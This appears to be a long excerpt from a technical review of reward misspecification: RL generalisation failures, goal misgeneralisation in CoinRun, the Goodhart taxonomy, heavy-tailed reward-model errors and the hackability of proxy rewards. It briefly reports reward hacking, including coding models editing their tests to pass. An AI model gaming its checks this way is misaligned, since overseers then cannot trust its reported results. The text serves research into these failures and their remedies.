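With the deeper network, the gap between training levels and new ones was under 2 percentage points at 4,000 training levels and had almost disappeared at 16,000. The three-layer network still had a small gap at 16,000. Closing the gap took far more levels in a maze game where the agent could see only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 mazes.

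The same group extended the test to sixteen generated games, including CoinRun, under the name Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. Larger networks did better on new levels. In many of the games, once the training set was big enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels. This is unusual, because more data normally makes a training set harder to fit. The researchers attribute the improvement to easier levels teaching skills that help with harder ones.

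In another experiment, the researchers gave agents the same levels in the same order every time, much as Atari games do, and ended each attempt at the first failure. The agents seemed to make progress, becoming competent at the first several levels. When the researchers drew the levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

With just 500 CoinRun levels to train on, standard remedies such as penalising large weights or masking random parts of the image also improved results on new levels, and making some of the agent's actions random during training helped more than any of them. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who saw a slight improvement from random starting positions during training. They argued that agents could memorise despite the noise, and that noise during evaluation did not reveal it.

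### Why a correct reward was not enough

When RL reinforces a successful attempt, it ties the agent's actions to whatever was on the screen at the time, including details that may be irrelevant to the task. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) rewarded an agent for moving right through 47 training levels of Sonic the Hedgehog. The pixels that most affected the agent's choices included the timer in the corner, since time passes as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the same training reward. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The gain is fairly modest, perhaps because other irrelevant things, such as clouds, also move as the character does.

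A small example shows why training does not remove the useless feature. Suppose the agent decides whether to jump from the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the position of an obstacle and x₂ is the clock. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, each update changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, they stay equal, and the clock contributes half of the sum behind every decision. The agent still plays perfectly in training, because only the sum of the weights matters while the two features are equal. On a new level the features differ, and the agent jumps at the wrong time.

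Song and colleagues write the general case as φ(s) = h(f(s), g(s)), where s is the true state of the game, f is the part of the picture that means the same on every level, g is the part that changes from level to level, and h combines them into what the agent sees. On a single level, many mixtures of f and g give the same reward. For a simple linear control problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on g. Extra levels help because g keeps changing, so only a policy based on f earns reward on all of them.

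The choice of network also matters, and a bigger network is not always more prone to memorise. Song and colleagues gave three networks only the useless part g in another control task, so that they could succeed only by memorising. The three-layer network could memorise 30 levels. The deeper network from the CoinRun experiments, with almost the same number of parameters, could memorise 2 levels but not 5, and a still larger version could not memorise even 2. This may partly explain why deeper networks did better on new CoinRun levels.

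Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that agents could still generalise poorly even if every misleading feature were removed. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. The map is always correct, and with practice the robot can read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

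The reward is correct here, and the map is the right thing to look at. But a limited set of training zoos is consistent with several ways of reading maps, and the robot cannot tell which of them is right in a new zoo. Ghosh and colleagues treat each possibility as a separate world. A policy's expected reward in a new zoo is its average reward over those worlds, weighted by how probable each is given the training zoos. Looking through windows can have the best average even though it is not the best policy in any single world, since in each world some way of reading the map is always right.

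In another of their examples, an agent has to name what is in a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. In training it learns the correct label for every picture, so the best policy there always gives the same answer to the same picture. Suppose that for a new picture the most likely label is right with probability 0.8 and one other label is right with probability 0.2. An agent that keeps giving the most likely label, for up to 100 turns, loses 20 points on average, while one that tries the other label after a mistake loses only 0.2. If the agent can't remember its earlier guesses, its best policy is to choose labels at random, in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. Here that ratio is 2 to 1, and the agent loses 0.8 points on average.

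Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping random selections of levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them. With 200 training levels, the combined policy beat a standard method on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, the standard agent did worse on new mazes than before training, while the combined policy avoided this decline. Training several policies without the penalty gave part of the benefit, so the penalty their theory suggested does not explain the whole gain.

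### The right skills and the wrong goal

CoinRun agents trained on enough levels played new ones almost as well as old ones, but the level generator always put the coin at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a changed setting keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward specified.

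The agent did pick up some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. Even that difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The CoinRun agent had the correct reward and 100,000 training levels, but "reach the coin" and "go right" fitted all of them equally well, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This failure differs from overfitting in the strict sense, because the agent did well on new levels of the kind it had trained on. It also differs from reward hacking, because the agent scored badly on its own reward once the coin had moved, whereas the boat scored highly on the reward it was trained on.

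When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, instead of at the end of the level, in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze game where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese near the top right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

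In other tests, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest but none for keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest. The boat had also pursued a means instead of an end, but it was rewarded for the means.

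It is debatable whether the CoinRun agent literally had a "goal". Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall. The part that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had therefore generalised differently, and neither had learned to favour the coin. The researchers offer a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, but they applied it only to a small grid world and say that it quickly becomes impractical in larger settings. It is safer to claim only that the agent competently did something other than what it was rewarded for.

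### What carries over to pretrained language models

All these agents learned a game or simulation without first learning about the world from text. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 2,000 publications on RL environments and found that the field has since split into work that mainly uses language models, which bring prior knowledge to a task, and work that still studies generalisation within particular domains. The game agents belong to the second group. Most networks in such work had fewer than a million parameters, and the CoinRun agent encountered coins only as patches of pixels that always appeared next to a wall.

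Level counts such as the 10,000 an agent needed in a platform game do not show how many programming problems a language model needs, because the language model has already been trained on a great deal of code. These experiments also do not show whether RL on one kind of task improves a language model on others, which researchers tested directly in 2025 and 2026. Prior knowledge could resolve some of the ambiguity that misled the CoinRun agent. A model trained on text about video games may already associate coins with reward. But if its prior knowledge favours the wrong interpretation, and both interpretations earn the same reward in training, the reward cannot correct the mistake.

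Ghosh and colleagues' argument applies wherever limited training leaves an agent uncertain, so in principle it covers language models too. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because a language model can usually see its earlier attempts in the same conversation. Unlike the agent that kept guessing the same label, it therefore has the information it needs to try something else.

Prior knowledge helps least when the reward itself is wrong. Circling the lagoon earned more points than racing, so even an agent that understood boat races would have scored higher by circling. Such an agent might race properly at first and never try the lagoon, so training would have no circling to reinforce. But greater ability also makes such tricks easier to find, and in the motorway simulation it was the larger networks that found one.

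## Four ways a proxy fails, and why rare large errors matter, 2018 to 2025

The British banks and their customers broke the link between a proxy and a goal by changing their behaviour for their own profit, while the circling boat broke it by finding a part of the game where points had little to do with racing. The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this link can break in a blog post (Garrabrant, 2017, *Goodhart Taxonomy*), and Manheim and Garrabrant defined them more carefully the next year. The four are called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and each needs a different remedy.

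### Regressional: noise in the proxy

If a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, choosing the highest scores selects partly for the goal and partly for noise. Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who might be only 6 feet 3 inches tall.

In training, the noise can come from a reward model, a neural network that developers train to predict human judgements and then use to assign rewards. If its scores depend partly on things unrelated to quality, training rewards those things too.

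The size of the effect is easy to derive when both parts follow a bell curve. Let G be the goal, Z the noise and M = G + Z the proxy, where G and Z are independent, normally distributed and average zero. For any number k, the covariance between the remainder G − kM and the proxy M is

Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(Z))

This is zero when k = Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(Z)). For quantities like these, zero covariance means independence, so with this k the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. The expected goal at a score of m is therefore

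E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, a score of 3 predicts a goal of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is luck. A score of 6 predicts a goal of 3. The predicted goal is lower than the score but rises with it, so this mechanism alone cannot make the goal decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the formula to make this point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The goal eventually fell in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another mechanism was at work.

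The remedy is to shrink each score by the factor k before relying on it. If every option has the same amount of noise, shrinking prevents disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged, since the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value. In other cases, correcting the scores can change the choice. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a goal whose values have a variance of 1 and a proxy that adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. A score of 9.2 then almost certainly means a goal value of −0.8, while a score of −9 almost certainly means a goal value of 1, so the option with the lower score is better.

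Shrinking a proxy score correctly requires knowing how its noise behaves. If that is unknown, a second proxy with independent errors can be used to evaluate whatever the first one selected, without the bias from that selection. Held-out test sets serve this purpose in machine learning.

### Extremal: outside the familiar range

Strong selection on a proxy favors extreme values, where the proxy's usual relation to the goal may fail. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball, even though greater height usually helps a player.

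Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure. In one, the relation is the same everywhere, but someone described it too simply, for example by fitting a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. In the other, the relation changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.

Gao and colleagues point out that if longer answers were always better in the data a reward model learned from, it may score longer answers higher without limit. Training against it then lengthens answers beyond the point where length helps. In other experiments, they had seen trained models give very long answers where short ones would have been better.

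A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a model that gives only three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C is the worst answer and has the highest score. Because C is rare, the correlation between score and quality over the model's ordinary output is still 0.88, which most people would consider excellent. If a company keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of *n*, average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because A displaces B. It then falls to 0.76 with 16 draws and 0.47 with 100, because more batches contain a C.

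The remedy is to optimise less. One method, quantilisation, picks at random from the top fraction *f* of ordinary outputs, ranked by the proxy, instead of taking the top-scoring one. In the example, a random pick from the top 51% is C about 4% of the time and A otherwise, so average quality is 0.88, higher than taking the top-scoring output from any number of draws. In general, if the proxy overstates the goal by at most *c* on average over ordinary outputs, it overstates it by at most *c*/*f* on average over the top fraction, because at worst all the overstatement falls in that fraction.

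Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone still has to supply a trustworthy set of ordinary outputs and estimate *c*. They also warn that lowering *f* can appear to improve results until a sudden failure. Another remedy, regularisation, penalises a policy for moving far from familiar behaviour.

### Causal: raising the proxy by the wrong route

In a causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the method used to raise the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and start practising basketball, which improves their skill without making them taller. The intervention can also change the relation between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind-speed data to decide where to build windmills, and then builds so many that they slow the wind.

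Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in 2017, but answer length is one. Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be longer and better. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and training can increase the reward by making answers longer without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like the regressional case in their experiments, with the goal lagging behind the proxy.

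Causal failures disappear when a developer only chooses among existing cases. If nobody has padded the answers, picking the longest of ten still tends to pick an informative one. RL can instead make every answer longer, so the same reward model may be safer for choosing between answers than for training. A developer who needs to raise the proxy directly can first check that doing so raises the goal, for instance by padding some answers and asking readers whether they prefer them.

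### Adversarial: someone else's goal

An adversarial failure occurs when another agent, pursuing its own goal, breaks the link between the proxy and the designer's goal. In a story that may be a legend, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A comparable case in training is a coding model that edits its tests. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, lists this among the observed kinds of reward hacking. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

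Whether such a model is an adversary is debatable, because training reinforces whatever earns a pass, even if the model has no goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant argue that adversarial behavior doesn't require an outside enemy, because a search through a large enough range of policies is bound to include some that act adversarially.

A partial remedy is to keep the proxy secret or out of reach, for example by storing the tests where the model cannot edit them. Garrabrant thinks secrecy is unlikely to work against adversaries much smarter than people, and writes that researchers understand very little about what would work.

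*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some force. Manheim and Garrabrant describe adversaries as working through the other three mechanisms, so the category identifies who causes the failure more than how it happens. The original law concerns a regularity that collapses, but in the regressional formula each extra point of score predicts the same gain in the goal at a score of 6 as at 3.

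The categories also overlap in real cases. Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law. The merry-go-round roughly fits that mechanism, though the companies wanted to earn interest and distorted M3 only as a side effect. The authorities themselves ended the banking cartel, so that case is closer to a causal failure.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation pressure grows, the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. They offer this as a rough guide, without experiments to support it. If it is right, a proxy that works well under light pressure may still fail through the later mechanisms when the pressure increases.

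### Heavy and light tails

The regressional formula assumed normal noise, which almost never takes very large values. A normal error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. By contrast, an error whose chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1 exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws and 100 once in a million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition. An error X is heavy-tailed if

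e^(*tx*) × P(X > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞, for every *t* > 0

In other words, the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Otherwise the error is light-tailed.

The tail of the error distribution determines how a very high score is likely to arise. Suppose the goal value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the error is independent of it, and an output scores 20. If the error has the same normal distribution, each most likely contributed 10, because one value of 20 is far rarer than two values of 10. If the error follows the 1/*x*³ rule, the output most likely has an ordinary goal value and an error of about 20. Errors that large occur once in 8,000 draws, whereas a goal value of 10 practically never occurs.

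Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for outputs that score above a threshold, and related results about KL penalties. When the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal returns to its ordinary average as the threshold rises, so selecting for extreme scores gives no improvement on average. When the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as the threshold rises. Both proofs assume that the error is independent of the goal.

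### How selective one can be

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens on the way to that limit. It keeps only the top fraction α of options by proxy score and calculates the correlation between proxy and goal within that group. If the correlation is near zero, further selection is useless, which the paper calls the weak form of Goodhart's law; if it is negative, further selection does harm, which the paper calls the strong form.

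When the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group approaches zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter, and the expected value of the goal keeps rising.

Their results for other kinds of noise are easiest to follow when the goal lies between 0 and 1. To clear a threshold of 10, an option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and an option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10. If the errors are exponential, options that clear the threshold overshoot it by the same amount on average, however large an error they needed. Scores within the selected group then contain no information about the goal. For a goal spread evenly over its range, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that once the threshold is high enough, raising it further does not change the expected goal of the selected options.

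Power-law errors behave differently because the overshoot grows with the error required. For 1/*x*³ errors, the overshoot averages half the required error. Among the options that clear the threshold, those with a goal of 0 therefore score higher on average (15) than the better options with a goal of 1 (14.5).

The expected goal first rises with the threshold and then falls back. At a threshold of 2, an option with a goal of 1 is eight times as likely to pass as one with a goal of 0. At a threshold of 100, it is only about 3% more likely to pass, so the selected options are hardly better than a random sample.

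This analysis gives a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed noise, especially power-law noise. If ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal, and ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), one should not select a fraction smaller than about ε. The limit for normal noise is much looser, at roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)).

| Correlation between proxy and goal | Most selective choice, heavy-tailed noise | Most selective choice, normal noise |
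|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 49% | Top 12% |
| 0.99 | Top 14% | About one in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | Top 1% | No practical limit |

Further selection beyond the heavy-tailed limit may reduce the goal, while beyond the normal limit the goal still rises, but the proxy becomes a poor guide to differences within the selected group.

The heavy-tailed rule would rule out a lot of ordinary practice. Under it, a company could keep the best of 64 answers, the top 1.6%, only with a correlation of about 0.9999. But the rule can be far too strict, because it does not account for how good the best options might be. When the goal also follows a power law, exceptional scores more often come from exceptional options. In one such example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the rule would stop selection at about one option in 256, but the harm began only at about one in 4 million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the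 error's, the correlation within the selected group approaches 1, so the proxy improves with selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. The designer's proxy was based on a correct estimate of the user's original taste but an underestimate of the drift. Across 100,000 randomly chosen versions of the system, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling, but it does show how a modest mistake about people's reactions can produce a few very large errors.

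### When the error depends on the goal

All the formulas so far assume the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad options are equally likely to be overrated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two cases.

In the first, the goal and the error are normal, with variances *a* and *b*, but they may have a covariance *c*. Among options that score above a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is approximately

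*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Setting *c* to zero gives the regressional fraction again. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 for independent errors. It falls to 0.6 if *c* = 0.5, when the proxy tends to overrate good options, and rises to 0.75 if *c* = −0.25, when it tends to underrate them. It rises in the second case because an option that scores highly despite being underrated must be very good.

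Within the selected group, the correlation between proxy and goal still shrinks towards zero, because the scores bunch together just above the threshold and their order depends largely on noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law because the goal keeps rising. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that *a* + *c* is positive. But *a* + *c* is the covariance between proxy and goal, so in this normal case the goal rises for any proxy that is positively correlated with it before selection.

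The second case is much worse. The goal is never negative, and the errors are heavy-tailed, with the largest occurring mainly when the goal is close to zero. Selecting for the proxy therefore drives the goal down to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. In the model, an error ten times the minimum size typically comes with a goal of around 0.01 for one tail and around 0.001 for a lighter one. The example proves that dependence between the goal and the errors can be disastrous, but it assumes the link between large errors and bad outcomes and gives no reason to think that real proxies have it.

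The two papers also define the same terms differently. The 2024 definitions are based on the correlation within the selected group, while the 2025 definitions are based mainly on the goal's final value.

| Goal and error | What happens to the goal | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Stops rising | Weak | Weak |
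| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Largest errors occur with the lowest goals | Falls to its minimum | Not considered in this form | Strong |

When errors are independent of the goal, then, the "strong" form of 2024 removes the gains from selection but leaves the goal no worse than its starting average. The goal can fall below that average only if the error depends on it in some way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already given an example of such dependence in which selection makes the expected goal infinitely negative. The error in their example averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower.

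### Tails and dependence in real reward models

The reward models that researchers have tested mostly look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, one small and one medium-sized. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and used the medium-sized one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the medium-sized model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing above 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. The chat model would almost never have written the highest-scoring string.

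This evidence is indirect because they could measure only the scores, and the goal was unknown. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and any search can cover only a tiny part of the possible strings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments had to use artificially heavy-tailed rewards. According to the paper, unfamiliar prompts or occasional strange outputs could still produce rare, very large scores.

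The theorems imply that the goal should keep rising if errors are light-tailed and independent of it, but Gao and colleagues measured declines. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal. They also show that the goal can stop rising even when the proxy is unbiased. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is perfectly accurate except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all very high scores come from answers in that middle range with large positive errors. As the threshold for selection rises, the expected quality of the selected answers levels off at 1.

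Real reward models behave similarly on problems with definite answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, using several leading reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out.

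That combination can cause a decline even when every distribution is normal. The highest of *n* normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln *n*), where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. At small *n* the higher average of the correct answers matters most, but as *n* grows, the wider spread of the wrong ones takes over. Using *c* for correct and *w* for wrong, the two highest scores are level at about

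*n*\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point comes at about 7 answers. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it comes at about 3,000. The formula ignores the proportion of answers that are correct, so it gives only the rough scale of the turning point.

In Yano and colleagues' tests, accuracy did fall with more answers for some combinations of problem and reward model, but improved or levelled off for others. They also turned the formula into a stopping rule that needs no answer key. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and stops drawing answers once the estimated turning point has passed. It would mislead if wrong answers had the higher average. With the reward model most prone to this drop in accuracy, the rule improved accuracy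 on the problems where extra answers did harm.

On this evidence, dependence between error and goal is more likely than heavy tails to cause problems in current reward models. Heavy tails may still matter for other rewards. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system whose reward is its profit will sometimes receive enormous rewards. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward would remove these extremes, but would also remove any incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

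A pass-or-fail reward has a cap built in, so it cannot have heavy-tailed errors, but a forced pass still earns the full reward.

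## When an agent's reward function is safe to maximise, 2020 to 2024

Noise and heavy tails affect how far a proxy's score for a single output can be from the true value. An RL agent acts over many steps in a world with limited resources, and it can do harm even if its reward measures one part of the goal perfectly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first presented in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how severe this harm can be when the reward omits some of what people value.

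### Rewards that leave something out

The model describes the world as a list of attributes. People want more of each, but the attributes compete for the same resources, and the agent's reward includes only some of them.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the scores for these four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with low scores on these two and high scores on the others, and that no score can fall below zero.

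| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As long as diversity is above its minimum, the system can reduce it a little further and use the freed attention to raise revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The large bonus in Holmström and Milgrom's teaching example likewise pushed classroom discussions to their minimum.

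In the table, the floor of zero limits the damage. Without such a floor, there may be no limit. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising the reward eventually pushes overall value below any given level, whichever attributes the designers chose to reward and whatever method the agent uses.

The theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this assumption, because each extra unit of revenue is then worth less while each lost unit of well-being does more harm. If people were always willing to swap one unit of revenue for one of well-being, and both always took the same amount of resources to produce, the agent could shift resources for ever without changing the overall value.

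Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably designed reward is a gain in overall value. But the agent then has to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is to keep changing the reward. At each review, the designers work out how much value a little extra attention to each attribute would add, and reward the attributes where it would add most. At the start of the example, extra attention to revenue adds seven times as much value as extra attention to diversity, so rewarding revenue is right. Once all four attributes reach 5, revenue no longer has this advantage and the designers should stop.

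This procedure guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the reviews happen. If the agent might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues dropped the assumption about shared resources and looked for proxies that would be safe in any environment. They call a goal and a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

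J_goal(π) < J_goal(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. If no such policies exist, a change that raises the proxy can leave the true reward where it was, but can never lower it.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true values are [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen. To earn more proxy reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of the other two rooms, and the most it can neglect in exchange is the kitchen. The owner is never worse off, so this proxy is safe.

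The proxy [1, 0, 0] is not safe to maximise. It gives a reward of 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, but the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2.

A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the numbers. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is safe, because any two rooms together are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is unsafe, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

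The safe cases depend on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If it can also act at random, the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on average under this proxy, while always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0. The owner ranks them the other way, valuing the first at 0.5 and the second at 1. This matters because policies in training usually involve some randomness.

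### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The robot example reflects a general fact about RL. A policy's total reward is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and F(s, a) is the visit count, the expected number of times that the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. The total is therefore linear in the visit counts: the rewards act as fixed weights, and only the counts depend on the policy.

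Suppose a proxy gives weight 1 to one count, *x*, and the goal gives weight 1 to both *x* and another count, *y*. Raising *x* by 0.1 and lowering *y* by 0.2 raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the goal by 0.1. If policies can be random, small adjustments like this are always available somewhere, and a harmful one exists for almost any two rewards with different weights. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies only two kinds of proxy are safe. One ranks every policy exactly as the goal does. The other gives every policy the same reward, so an agent can learn nothing from it. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both.)

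Considering only sensible policies doesn't help much, because the result still holds for policies that are nearly deterministic or nearly optimal on the proxy. According to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work, it also holds for policies close enough to a given starting policy.

The result does not hold for a finite list of policies, such as the eight sets of rooms that the deterministic robot can clean. For such a list there is always a safe proxy that differs from the goal and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, any reward that isn't constant ranks the policies in one order or its exact reverse, so it either fully agrees or fully conflicts with the goal. According to the later summary, the exception for finite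 lists is unlikely to be of much practical use, because the safe proxy can be the goal itself with a tiny change.

A correct reward can also fail if the agent trains in an imperfect simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for large sets of policies, some policy will beat another in the simulation and lose to it in reality, unless the simulation ranks them all correctly or all equally. Even limiting the agent to a finite set of policies does not always prevent this.

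### Narrow tasks and worst cases

Skalse and colleagues argue that their theorem applies even to narrow tasks. If people reward a robot only for washing dishes, that reward is a proxy for their broader values, and by the theorem the pair is hackable. For instance, one policy might wash an extra plate but break a vase on the way. They conclude that a reward must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and they think encoding those values may be impossibly hard. They suggest that alternatives such as imitating people may be more promising, and that developers who do train on a learned reward should check the resulting policy before deploying it.

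This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because hackability is a worst-case test. A proxy fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". In their example, a policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change would make the dishwashing reward hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy and nobody would object if it did.

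The broken vase is more worrying, because a robot could easily discover that rushing gets more plates washed. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because it doesn't cover how training moves from one policy to another. But it does rule out a proxy that people can maximise safely without knowing anything about the training. Skalse and colleagues infer that developers have to limit either the policies available to the agent or the amount of optimisation.

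### When training hits a wall

Karwowski and colleagues studied the path training takes. The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more of it. Training on the proxy roughly follows the path that increases proxy reward most steeply, until no further increase is possible.

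A walk across a field works the same way. Suppose the proxy is the distance walked east and the goal is the distance towards the north-east, so the two directions are 45° apart. Each metre walked due east gains 0.71 metres towards the north-east. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 30° east of due south, and can only get further east by following it. Each metre along the fence gains 0.5 metres to the east but loses 0.26 metres towards the north-east, so the proxy keeps rising while the goal falls.

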